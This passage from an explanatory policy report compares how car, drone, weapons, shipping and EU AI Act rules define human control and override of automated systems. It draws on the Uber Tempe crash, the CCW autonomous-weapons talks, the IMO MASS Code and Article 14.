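The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and lost track of her direction with each change. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second at that point to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

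The operator had been looking at a phone and glanced up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked afterwards.

At 43 miles per hour, the car was about 108 metres away when it first detected Herzberg. Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 27 metres. If it had alerted the operator as soon as it detected something in the road, the operator would have had about 4.2 seconds to start braking. This is a best-case estimate, because the software had not yet predicted that the object would cross the car's path. Even so, the car had useful information for several seconds before it alerted the operator, who got only a fifth of a second of warning.

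Uber had also removed other protections. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving. If a collision was already unavoidable, Uber's software would not brake hard and relied on the operator to respond. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers seldom checked the footage.

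The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little to keep them from trusting the software too much. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to brake in the Tempe crash, but Uber's design relied on the operator alone in the last seconds. Regulation 157 requires the car to deal with an emergency itself, however attentive the driver is. That would have been much better in Tempe, although it depends on software that recognises a pedestrian with a bicycle.

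### When nobody is in the driving seat

A car without a driver has nobody to receive a transition demand, so the rules instead require it to be able to reach a safe stop unaided and allow a person elsewhere to help it continue.

California has defined the remote human's role most precisely. Under its earlier rules, the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a single "remote operator" engaged and monitored the car, and might or might not be able to drive it. The rules that the state approved in April 2026 split the job in two. A *remote assistant* gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and can give it a new goal or tell it to stop safely. A *remote driver* does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. The state revised both definitions to match SAE's vocabulary after companies complained that its draft did not fit industry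 practice.

Suppose a driverless taxi stops behind a lorry that is unloading in its lane. The car sends a request for help, and an assistant looks at its camera pictures and suggests going round on the left. The car then plans the path, checks for oncoming traffic and steers. A 20-second wait for the assistant's answer delays the passengers by that long. If a remote driver were steering instead, with a total lag of half a second at 30 miles per hour, the car would travel almost seven metres before a correction took effect.

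Remote drivers need a state permit and no serious driving offences on their record, and those who drive heavy trucks must obey limits on working hours. Remote assistants need an ordinary driving licence and training for each type of request. Both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there.

An assistant's override can stop the car but not steer it, and it depends on a working link. California requires companies to have a backup communications network for monitoring the car and to describe what the car does if the link weakens or fails. They must also state the average and maximum delay between car and assistant and show that their operations can handle it. The rules set no limit on that delay, an approach close to the one the UK's CAA has taken to drone links.

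California's rules do set deadlines for responding to emergency services and other officials. Staff who know the car's situation must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials ask a company to keep its cars out of an area, it must send that instruction to its fleet within two minutes. According to Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, police can also cite the company for its cars' traffic violations.

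The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers both cars that need a "user-in-charge" and cars that don't. If a car needs one, the system must give that person enough time to prepare to take control, though the Act does not specify how many seconds, and the car must cope safely if the person fails to respond. While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for the way it drives. This immunity generally ends when the person takes over or the transition period runs out. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must ensure that someone or something detects problems and responds to them. Much of the scheme depends on secondary rules, and in 2025 the government was aiming to have it fully working in the second half of 2027.

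Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. In EU and UK drone law, a flight is autonomous only if the pilot cannot intervene. A drone with a working but unused "land now" button would therefore count as automated, while a car with an equivalent button could count as autonomous if nobody was monitoring it.

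International rules are newer, and their vocabulary is less settled. The UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It relies on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave countries six months to object. If more than a fifth of them do, the draft, which would become Regulation 185, fails.

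According to a submission summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft used the word "remote" 19 times but defined only "remote termination". The submission asked the drafters to distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing. Both terms describe a car that needs help with a tactical decision, such as whether to go round an obstacle, but still does all the driving. "Intervention" in this sense is much closer to advice than it is in drone law.

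The new regulation may also affect the ten-second rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from Regulation 157. A manufacturer could then defend its handover timing in a safety case instead of meeting the fixed figures. This would allow better designs but make it harder for outsiders to check how long a particular car waits.

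### Applying the car rules to drones

The most useful idea for drones is to have the software keep control until the person shows some sign of being ready. The console in the Nogales crash had no such safeguard. A drone station could keep the autopilot engaged until the pilot has selected the right aircraft, matched the controls and confirmed the drone's height and mode.

Regulation 157's approach to inputs would also suit drones, because the EU and Canadian drone texts do not specify how much of a flight an intervention must affect. A drone manual could state, for each command, which functions the pilot takes over and which the software keeps. A "descend" command, for example, might override the planned height and leave obstacle avoidance running.

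The rule for planned events also suits drones, but the calculation is different. Suppose a drone is approaching an area without radio coverage, and its nearest safe landing site is 1.5 kilometres away. It waits 10 seconds for the pilot, then needs 100 seconds to reach the site at 15 metres per second and 30 seconds to descend. It must therefore request help while it still has at least 140 seconds of battery power, plus a reserve. The car on the motorway needed 19 seconds from the request to a standstill.

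A stopped car may block a lane and get hit from behind, but it uses no energy to stay there. A hovering drone drains its battery, and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air. So a drone has to end a minimum risk manoeuvre by landing, which requires a suitable place and a way of checking that nobody is standing there.

The ten-second figure should not carry over to drones. It assumes a driver who can look up, see the same road as the car and feel it brake. A remote pilot has a screen and a delayed link, and may also be responsible for other aircraft. In the earlier example of one pilot with ten drones, about a third of all calls would still be waiting after ten seconds because the pilot was busy with another drone. Each of those drones would begin its fallback even though its pilot was awake, trained and at the console. A camera that checked the pilot's eyes, as a car checks its driver's,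 would not detect the problem.

Remote assistance is therefore the closer model for most drone fleets. Wing's pilots already work much like California's remote assistants, and coordinators under the proposed Part 108 would too. Drone rules could directly adopt the part of California's two-minute rule that lets one instruction move a whole fleet. If a gust front reaches ten drones at once, a single "return or land" command to all of them would eliminate the last drone's wait of four and a half minutes.

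California also keeps remote driving as a separate job with stricter qualifications, whereas the FAA's proposal would rule out hand steering for everyone. Drone operators who want to keep steering by hand could cite California's approach as a precedent. The comparison is limited because a remote driver who loses the video feed can stop the car and wait, while a drone would still be in the air.

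## Human control rules for weapons, ships and high-risk AI

Regulation 157 gives a driver ten seconds to take over and lists the movements that count as doing so. Rules for autonomous weapons, ships with little or no crew, and high-risk AI mostly set no time limit and list no movements. A ten-second handover makes little sense for a weapon that flies out of radio contact, and a list of driving movements doesn't apply to a recruiter reviewing ranked applicants. The drafters of these rules have tried to define control by the limits a person sets in advance, the responsibility a person carries, or the power to reject what the software proposes.

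### How "meaningful human control" began

In March 2013 the British government told Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons, responded with a paper that April. The group wanted the government to explain what the human would do, and called for "meaningful human control" over each attack.

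The group's second paper, written for diplomats in November 2013, divided the phrase into information, action and accountability. The people planning an attack need to know about the target area, why the system suggested a particular target, and what effects the weapon will have there. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who weighed the information and carried out the attack must answer for the result.

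Nothing in that list requires an override. A gun crew that knows its target and fires deliberately would meet its requirements, even though nobody can call back an artillery shell. In a 2016 paper, Article 36 added the potential for timely intervention. The paper also explained "meaningful human control" through two cases that most people would reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control at all. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding what is happening. Meaningful control has to be more than the second case, and Article 36 left states to negotiate how much more. Philosophers have since developed a fuller theory of meaningful human control.

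### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 text refers to human judgment rather than control, and requires a weapon's design to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. It expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. US policy therefore classes a warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles as autonomous, even if a sailor is watching and ready to stop it. Under EU law, by contrast, a drone flight with a working stop command is not an autonomous operation.

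In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the "appropriate" level of human judgement is not fixed and can vary with the weapon, the setting and the function within a weapon. People can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without steering it. The government added that somebody could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement if they only pressed a button to approve each strike the system recommended.

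Article 36 also objected to an operator who merely presses a button, so the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. But Article 36 wants to examine each attack, whereas the directive's main sentence concerns the weapon's design. A good design allows the operator to exercise judgement but doesn't ensure that the operator does. A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

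The directive's detailed provisions are firmer than its main phrase. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A weapon that has lost its link cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement when it can no longer stay within those limits. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases from sudden attack are exempt from that review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

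### The UN experts' draft

International talks on autonomous weapons have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one country can block a new rule.

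From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its draft of 18 December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combined the American term "judgement" with Article 36's term "control", and replaced "meaningful" with the milder "context-appropriate". The draft then listed measures for putting this into practice, most of them limits set before launch.

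| Stage | Article 36's papers | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | Information on the target area, the reason for the target and the weapon's effects | Realistic testing, trained operators and, for most autonomous weapons, senior review | Legal review, testing, and limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements |
| During it | A positive human action to start each attack and, since 2016, the potential to intervene in time | The weapon stays within the commander's intended time and area, ends the engagement or asks the operator | The weapon cannot significantly change its mission without a person, and can be deactivated in time and/or disables itself |
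| After it | The people who assessed the information and attacked answer for the result | People remain bound by the law of war, and a significantly changed weapon goes back for testing | States ensure individual accountability and investigate incidents |

Because the draft's deactivation measure uses "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall would satisfy it by destroying itself when its time ran out. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had earlier asked states whether a person could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a Reaching Critical Will newsletter that follows the talks. The draft's list implies that a person at least sometimes can.

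Suppose a unit launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its sensors find a target and then dives into it. The operator sets it to attack air-defence radars within an area 10 kilometres by 10 kilometres for up to 40 minutes. Five minutes after launch, the radio link fails. Thirty minutes after launch, the munition finds a radar. A bus full of civilians has just stopped beside it.

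The radar is the right kind of target, inside the area and within the time limit, so the munition has kept to the operator's instructions, as the directive requires. The strike probably also complies with the draft's limits on area and duration, although it is debatable whether the operator could adequately anticipate its effects. The operator's information, which matters for Article 36's test, is 25 minutes old and does not include the bus. A strict reader would say that no person decided on this individual attack, while a lenient reader would treat the launch as the attack. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that operators of such weapons may not know exactly what they will strike, when or where.

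Tighter limits would have given the operator more control without any radio. If the munition had been limited to a one-kilometre square and ten minutes, it would have searched a hundredth of the area for a quarter of the time. The operator could have checked most of that square before launch, and little would have changed there before the strike.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, also wanted limits on targets. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to allow the others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. An operator may be right to target the bus at launch, but it may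 be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a tank would still be a military object. The ICRC's restriction would not protect a bus hit by a munition aimed at a radar, which calls for narrower limits on time and area.

### Why the words matter to states

One dispute is whether human control is a legal duty in itself or only a way of obeying existing law. Suppose an army launches autonomous munitions with no limits on area or time and, by luck, they hit only enemy tanks. If control is a separate duty, the army has broken it. Otherwise, a critic has to show that the army broke an existing rule, such as the ban on attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

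The clause's position in the draft was also relevant to this question. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says the chair moved it from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States have argued that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Other states see a gap because that law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines.

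By the time the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the phrase had become "control and human judgment". According to a UN machine transcript, Greece preferred the earlier order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to the UN text in the final stage of the talks. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It covers only humanitarian law, whereas the earlier text covered all international law. It still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment.

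Losing "predictability" and "reliability" probably does more harm than the change in word order. Most of the control in the draft happens before launch, when an operator can control an attack only by predicting what the weapon will do. The ICRC had described both requirements as essential to meaningful human control. The chair, presenting the report, said its safety measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a September meeting. That requirement keeps the aim but gives weapon reviewers less to test against.

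On the last day of the experts' session, the chair also put on record how to read the definition of an autonomous weapon, as a UN machine transcript shows. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon still falls within it if its operators chose only a category of targets, but a particular formation that they have identified themselves is a "specific group of targets", which the text treats differently. The munition looking for any radar in the square is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon, but it might not be one if sent against four particular radars that the crew had identified that morning.

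Türkiye joined the consensus but stated for the record that, in its reading, "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not mean constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose the form. Austria warned against a "myriad of national approaches" and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Groups that decide by consensus can sometimes agree on a phrase because their members expect to interpret it differently.

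### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. States gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

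About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. A proposal from seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, to open formal treaty negotiations did not win consensus. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

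As of early December 2026, no treaty specifically requires human control of autonomous weapons, whether described as "meaningful" or in other terms. The September elements are an agreed basis for further work, and the general law of war still applies.

The UN elements and the US directive both assign most duties to the state or its armed forces, even though individuals answer for unlawful attacks. Evidence of compliance would come largely from military files, including legal reviews, test reports, the limits set for each mission and the weapon's log. Contracts are useful too, and one that requires a time limit the operator can set is stronger evidence than a policy paper promising human control. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a March 2026 side event at which SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, presented procurement as the phase in which buyers specify how people and weapons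 will interact.

Outsiders would rarely see such evidence. The December draft only encouraged states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, with allowances for security and commercial secrets, and Türkiye insisted that nothing in the final report requires anyone to share source code or training data. A state could comply fully but be unwilling to release the evidence that would prove it.

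### A master for every ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, recommends in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* that every autonomous ship have a human master, the person in command, who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene. This applies whether software is navigating, someone on shore is steering, or a crew is on board.

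The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on the ship if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. When command passes to a centre or between centres, the new master should have enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking responsibility. The Predator pilot at Sierra Vista switched consoles without such preparation.

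The IMO defines "override" as taking over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. A master on board could therefore override a remote operator ashore as well as the software, much as a drone instructor with a buddy box can override a beginner.

The code's chapter on navigation recommends an override that is simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls, and able to give control "immediately". Elsewhere, the code recommends that the crew or remote operator have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume control. These recommendations are compatible if "immediately" means that the override should work as soon as someone uses it, and "ample time" means that the system should alert them well before they need to.

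Ships often give a person time to intervene because they are slow and visible from a distance. At 12 knots, a ship takes 20 minutes to cover four nautical miles. If its software alerts a master ashore to a drifting fishing boat that far ahead, the master can study the radar and camera images for ten minutes and still have two miles in which to turn. If the same ship's steering fails in a channel 200 metres from the bank, the master may have only about 32 seconds. The code handles such cases with "fallback states", safe conditions that designers define in advance and that the ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits.

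The code recommends that crew and remote operators always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". The experiments on long periods of supervision suggest that no staffing plan could guarantee that. The code also recommends designing watch duties to keep people attentive, a more modest goal that a company could test.

The rules also leave partly open how many ships one person may control. A centre approved to control one ship may need that approval reviewed to add another, and each ship needs its own document setting out its minimum staff. The chapter on staffing allows only one master per ship at a time but does not prevent a master from having more than one ship. Drone regulators face a similar problem, although a master with three ships in open sea has far more time to deal with each in turn than a pilot with three drones over a suburb.

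The code has been in effect since 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It applies to cargo ships and excludes warships. Under the timetable in the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, a working group is to plan a trial period from December 2026. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

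A government that uses the voluntary code can agree to waive chapters on specific functions, including the navigation chapter, which contains the "immediate" override. The general principles always apply, including the requirement for a responsible master who can intervene. The drafters evidently considered a responsible master more fundamental than an immediate override.

The code covers the ship's design and the company as well as the master, and it describes the evidence in unusual detail. A ship should carry a safety certificate with a record of how it will operate and divide tasks between people and systems. Surveyors test the ship's functions and its connection to each approved centre before the first certificate is issued and at each renewal. Remote operators should take part in realistic tests before certification. The ship's logs should be kept for at least 30 days and be detailed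 enough to reconstruct the whole operation, including automated decisions. An investigator could use them to measure how long a master took to respond to an alert.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI by its use and exempts systems used only for military purposes. Its "high-risk" category includes software that ranks job applicants, scores people for credit or helps run critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use.

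These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", but it does not define control over the system. For example, if a company uses software to rank 400 job applicants and a recruiter reviews the top 20, the recruiter does not review the other 380.

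The recruiter must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. If the software handles foreign qualifications badly, for example, the provider should explain this in the instructions, and the recruiter should be able to spot when it happens.

The recruiter must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, or over-trust in the software's output, but awareness may not be enough. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 2000, training about automation bias reduced the number of times people followed a wrong instruction from the software, but not the number of times they missed a problem the software had failed to report. The recruiter might therefore learn to reject a weak candidate ranked third, but would still be unlikely to discover a strong one ranked 380th. Having the recruiter read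 20 randomly chosen applications from the bottom of the list would help more than a warning about bias.

The person in charge of oversight must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. "Override" here means replacing a result, which does not have to happen within seconds. A recruiter, for example, can take an hour to override a rejection, provided that the rejection letter has not gone out automatically.

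Finally, the person must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Stopping the recruitment software is easy because the applications can wait, but stopping software that balances a gas network could itself be dangerous. The provider therefore has to design a safe state for the button to put the system in.

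Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, except in policing and border control where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. The second check may add less protection than expected, because two-person crews in the same experiment were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss unreported problems. But those crews worked together, and separate checks should be more independent, at least if the second person does not know what the first decided.

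Article 14 mainly governs how a system is designed, so its duties fall mainly on the provider that develops it. Another article requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article imposes a duty on the overseer personally. By contrast, a remote pilot is responsible for the flight under Part 107, and a ship's master is responsible for the ship. An overseer without personal liability has less reason to fear blame for the machine's mistakes, but also less reason to insist on slowing it down.

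The provider must include an assessment of the oversight measures in its technical documentation, and the deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. A regulator could learn more by comparing overrides with errors. Suppose an audit finds that 50 of the software's 1,000 recommendations were wrong. If the overseers rejected only two recommendations, they caught at most 4% of the mistakes, even if they were able to reject any of them. The number of overrides is not enough by itself, because two could be a perfect result if the software had made only two mistakes. Providers could also plant known errors in a test and count how many the overseers found, as the researchers who studied airline pilots did.

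Article 14 affects civil drones mostly indirectly. The AI Act leaves drone design to aviation law, and treats cars and ships' equipment similarly. It only requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new rules for those sectors. If a security company flies a drone with facial recognition software over a stadium, Article 14 and its two-person check apply to the software, while the EU's drone rules require the remote pilot to be able to intervene in the flight.

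## Why regulators struggle to define control

The security company with the facial recognition drone needs two kinds of override. Someone must be able to reject a mistaken match, and can take several minutes to do so. The remote pilot must be able to change the drone's course, perhaps within seconds, and doesn't need to look at faces. Most people would call both human control, although a person could be very good at one and bad at the other.

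### One word for three purposes

A law can use "control" to establish who is responsible for a flight, to describe what the equipment lets a person do, or to assure the public that the flight is safe. Suppose a delivery drone loses its command link for four minutes, flies home by itself and lands on its pad. The remote pilot was responsible for the flight the whole time, could not intervene for four minutes, and put nobody in danger. Whether the drone was under human control depends on which of the three purposes the law uses the word for.

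Definitions written for one purpose work poorly when officials use them for another. The EU's Article 2(17) describes a capability, but the EU uses it to sort flights by risk. As a result, a hobbyist's drone flying home after losing its link can look like an excluded flight.

Engineers are more disciplined about defining control, at least in principle. According to the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2017), they first describe the control system they intend. They specify the goals, inputs, processes and outputs that the designer fixes, and the authority that people or computers have over those the designer leaves open. Smith adds that engineers sometimes neglect this step, and that it gets harder where engineering meets law. A duty to "maintain control" leaves nearly all of these details undefined, including what the pilot controls and with which inputs.

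One remedy is to replace "control" with several more precise terms. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper from the standards organisation ASTM, separates authority (the power to give orders or make decisions), responsibility (the duty to carry out a task) and accountability (the obligation to answer for what happened). In the paper's view, software can have authority and responsibility, but only people and organisations can be accountable. On a delivery flight, the autopilot would have authority over the motors, and the company would be accountable for a crash.

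A rule that requires human control may also need to specify the human's role. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine roles that a person in an automated process might play, including correcting errors, keeping the system going when something fails, slowing it down, and taking responsibility. A pilot assigned to correct errors needs information and time, while one assigned to take responsibility needs the power to refuse a launch. If the rule doesn't specify the role, a company can comply by providing whichever is cheaper.

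"Humans in the Loop" describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to address an algorithm's weaknesses but overlook the new problems that the combination creates, such as a supervisor who stops checking because the software is usually right.

Better vocabulary would not have settled every dispute. The states negotiating over autonomous weapons already had separate words, "judgement" and "control", but they argued for years about which to use and in what order, largely because they disagreed about how much freedom to keep. Some definitions are vague because they are compromises, and their signatories would object to clearer wording.

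### Joysticks, seconds and "adequate"

Even if drafters agree on the purpose, a rule that defines what a pilot must be able to do by naming a device or a number may outlast the technology it describes. Pete Meachum of the US transport department told an industry event in July 2026 that officials had worried about this with the BVLOS rule, FedScoop reported. They did not want to be "tied in knots" in a few years because the rule excluded a new technology. The proposed ban on joystick designs carries the same risk. If somebody invents a manual control that works well over a slow link, the FAA would have to amend the rule or grant exceptions before anyone could use it.

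Numerical rules have the same problem. Regulation 157's ten-second wait took effect for faster cars in 2023, and by 2026 there was already a proposal to exempt cars approved under the newer regulation.

Loose wording lasts longer but is hard to enforce. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Michelle Duquette reviews the proposed Part 108 drawing on her experience as an aircraft dispatcher, someone who plans and monitors airline flights from the ground. The proposal requires "adequate communications coverage" without setting a threshold, and staff who are "familiar" with airspace restrictions without specifying how they would show it. An inspector who thinks a company's coverage is inadequate has nothing to measure it against until a drone goes missing.

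Duquette argues that a rule can set a measurable result and still leave the method open. The FAA used to define light-sport aircraft partly by a maximum weight, 1,320 pounds for those that operate from land. Since October 2025 it has instead limited stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wings can support the aircraft. Stall speed is just as easy to check as weight, and limiting it lets a heavier aircraft qualify if it handles safely.

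For drones, Duquette suggests a command link that is available more than 99% of the time, with a delay of no more than 250 milliseconds. These limits would be easier to enforce than the word "adequate". But on a 20-minute flight, 99% availability still allows 12 seconds without a link, and a drone at 60 miles per hour covers about 320 metres in that time. The drone in the crane example hit the crane with a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, which would meet the limit if it applies to each direction separately. A drone that avoids obstacles by itself would fail to meet the limit with a delay of 300 milliseconds, even if it never needed its pilot.

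A numerical threshold can also be badly wrong. For flights over people, Duquette gives an example in which the lowest of five density categories covers anywhere with fewer than one person per square metre. Manhattan, with roughly 0.03 residents per square metre, would fall into that category. This is only an illustration in an article, but a similar mistake in a regulation might take years to correct, and a rule that used the word "crowded" would have avoided it.

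Duquette would set a numerical threshold, allow waivers from it, and revise it with experience. Another common approach is to state the aim in law and leave the numbers to technical standards, as JARUS does for its highest air risk class. Standards are quicker to revise than laws, but this approach lets the committees that write them choose the numbers. Duquette points out that the proposal relies on "industry consensus standards" without specifying who sets them or how. Companies with the expertise to choose a sensible number often have to meet it themselves.

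### Tasks rather than aircraft

A perfectly clear number would still have to apply to something, and most drone rules apply it to a whole flight or a whole aircraft. The FAA argues in its automation framework that designers automate tasks, and that requirements should follow the task. It also separates control automation, such as an autopilot, from information automation, which calculates and presents what the pilot needs to know. Suppose a company sorts one delivery flight this way:

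| Task | FAA category | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the motors | Autonomous | Nothing |
| Avoiding another drone | Autonomous | Nothing directly |
| Holding height and heading | Supervised | Give a new height or heading |
| Deciding whether the weather allows a launch | Assistive | Decide, using the software's forecast |
| Working out how far the battery will last | Alternative | Check the estimate against the battery's voltage |

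The answer to "Can the pilot intervene?" differs in almost every row. Article 2(17) and Canada's section 901.32 apply that question once to the whole flight, so one working "return home" command would probably be enough for the answer to be yes under either text.

The battery row shows a gap in rules that cover only the controls. If the software overestimates the range, a pilot with every button the law requires may still send the drone on a trip it can't finish. The pilot can intervene, but the information behind the decision is wrong.

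Sorting by task explains well why control is hard to define, but it does less to settle the definition. The FAA warns that the automated tasks together form one operation, and that their combined complexity can become a significant risk. A pilot might manage each task alone but fail when three go wrong together. Courts and inspectors also need to judge the flight as a whole, and a police officer in a park cannot be expected to work through a table of tasks before deciding whether a drone is legal.

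The framework is also at an early stage. The FAA notes that aviation has no standard terminology for automation. The agency's list of unsolved problems includes how to judge whether a pilot can monitor and intervene when necessary, and how to identify skills that pilots no longer need. In its 2026 strategy, the FAA plans to use the framework to allow more complex drone operations by the end of the decade. Until it develops criteria for judging pilots' ability to intervene, the agency can specify which tasks they must be able to take over, but not how to tell whether they would succeed.

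### The person who takes the blame

Naming a person as the backstop may do more to assign blame than to prevent accidents if nobody has tested whether that person can intervene. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) compares this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

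One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode with fewer protections. A pilot pulled the nose up and the wings stalled, meaning that they met the air too steeply to hold the aircraft up. The stall warning then made things worse because it stopped at extreme angles, where the computer treated its readings as invalid. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Neither of the two pilots could feel through his control stick what the other was doing.

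French investigators described a combination of causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. Much of the American press coverage that Elish examined focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish traces part of the pattern to certification. Under the FAA guidance she cites, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over after a failure. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the malfunction is attributed to the pilot. A legal duty to be able to intervene can have the same effect, because it makes one person responsible for every failed intervention.

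The proposed Part 108 would remove the certificated pilot, but it might still leave someone to take the blame for failures they had little control over. The operations supervisor would be responsible for all of the company's drones without having to operate any of them. After a crash, a reporter or prosecutor could easily identify the supervisor.

Elish's article concerns public blame in the United States, not legal liability, and she doesn't think every automated system produces a crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on its manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already found the fault. Crumple zones seem more likely after a sudden, widely reported accident, when attention turns first to a visible operator.

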